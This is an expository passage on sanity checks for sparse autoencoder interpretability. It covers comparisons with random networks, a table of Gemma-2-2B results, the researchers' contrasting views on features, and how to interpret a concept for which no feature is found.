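If a good label shows that a model has learned a concept, SAEs for untrained models should not produce equally good labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, and a judge tested the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control where each token got a new random vector every time it occurred, the judge did little better than guessing.

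A feature can fire reliably on "Texas" even in a random network that has learned nothing about the state, because the network still gives the same word a similar vector each time. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to fire on just one or a few different tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to more varied tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract concepts.

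The researchers do not claim that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. They found a wider gap between trained and random versions in small models, and earlier studies of one-layer language models and chess models also found clear differences. A high score is therefore weak evidence for a feature that fires on a particular word, but could be stronger evidence for one that responds to the same idea in many words.

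Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the dictionary instead. In some SAEs, they fixed either the encoder or the decoder vectors at random values. In others, the decoder vectors could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The results below come from SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

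| Test | Fully trained | Decoder kept near random start | Decoder fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.88 | not given | about 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | not given | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The causal editing test replaces some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The test checks for dependence and not just correlation, so it is striking that the edit often worked with random directions.

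The main comparison uses the decoders that stayed near their random start, but these could still learn a substantial amount. A vector of length 1 that has a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can have a learned part of length 0.6. The fully fixed decoders are a stricter test, and their editing scores were noticeably lower. The test also trains a mask to choose which features to swap, so it can build a useful change by selecting from many random directions. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups of features by label before measuring any effects, which leaves much less room for this kind of selection. But Korznikov and colleagues show that even a successful edit does not prove that the individual features are the model's own units.

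Neither study tested transcoders. A random network also can't reproduce the Dallas result, because it gives no sensible answers for an intervention to change.

### What researchers think features are for

In their 2025 review of circuit research, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath treat attribution graphs as a way to generate hypotheses. They compare this to biologists cataloguing finch beaks before anyone had a theory of evolution. Mechanisms in a model are hard to guess in advance, so researchers need to explore with few assumptions before they test specific ideas with probes and interventions. On this view, a feature can be useful even if its boundaries are wrong, as long as it leads to an idea that survives other tests. Patel and colleagues took the same position in 2026, noting that graphs first suggested that Claude plans its rhymes, but later studies were needed to examine the planning properly.

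Others doubt that learned features are the model's own units. Paulo and Belrose based this doubt on the results of retraining their SAEs. Joshi and colleagues argue that training an SAE finds one set of directions that reconstructs the activations with few active features, but does not rule out other sets that would do as well. To separate two concepts, researchers need data in which one changes without the other. If every text about Texas also mentioned Dallas, no method could tell a Texas feature from a Dallas feature. Korznikov and colleagues are more hopeful about SAEs and describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate them.

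A third group judges methods by whether they help with practical problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems where it can measure progress on test tasks. It reports a case study in which the best method for suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested was a simple steering vector, not an SAE. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and even boring, but effective.

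Researchers still disagree about how SAEs perform by this standard. AxBench found that simple methods steer models better than SAEs do, but a reply argues that SAEs can outperform those methods. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), the page for a song that mocks both SAEs and their critics, mentions both. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task may not carry over to new conditions, and that causal analysis is needed to predict when it will. Nanda's two positions are compatible, because a graph can suggest a hypothesis and a probe can test it.

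### When no feature turns up

Failing to find a feature for a concept doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial data built from 3,200 known concepts. The most common concept appeared in about one example in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. SAEs with 3,200 features explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the concepts, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered concepts were among the most common, so a rare concept can be present in the activations without having a feature.

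Searches can also miss features. In two of the three graphs where Patel and colleagues' method found no group for the state or country, a person later found relevant features. The third graph had none, but the researchers had pruned these graphs to their 40 to 80 most influential nodes, which could have removed weaker features. Lindsey and colleagues may likewise have missed features for a planned word in the poems where they found none.

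A probe trained for the concept is a better test, because it doesn't depend on the dictionary having a feature for it. If the probe fails at every layer despite plenty of training examples, the concept is probably not linearly readable, although the model might represent it in a more complicated way. If the probe succeeds but changing what it reads has no effect on the answer, the model may not use that information, or it may have a backup mechanism that produces the same answer.

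When a method finds no feature for a concept, it also helps to try the method on a similar concept that the model clearly uses. For example, before concluding that a model doesn't represent which state a small town is in, a researcher could check that the method finds the state for larger towns. The model's answers are evidence too, because a model that reliably names the right state for the small town must have that information in some form, even if the dictionary has no feature for it.
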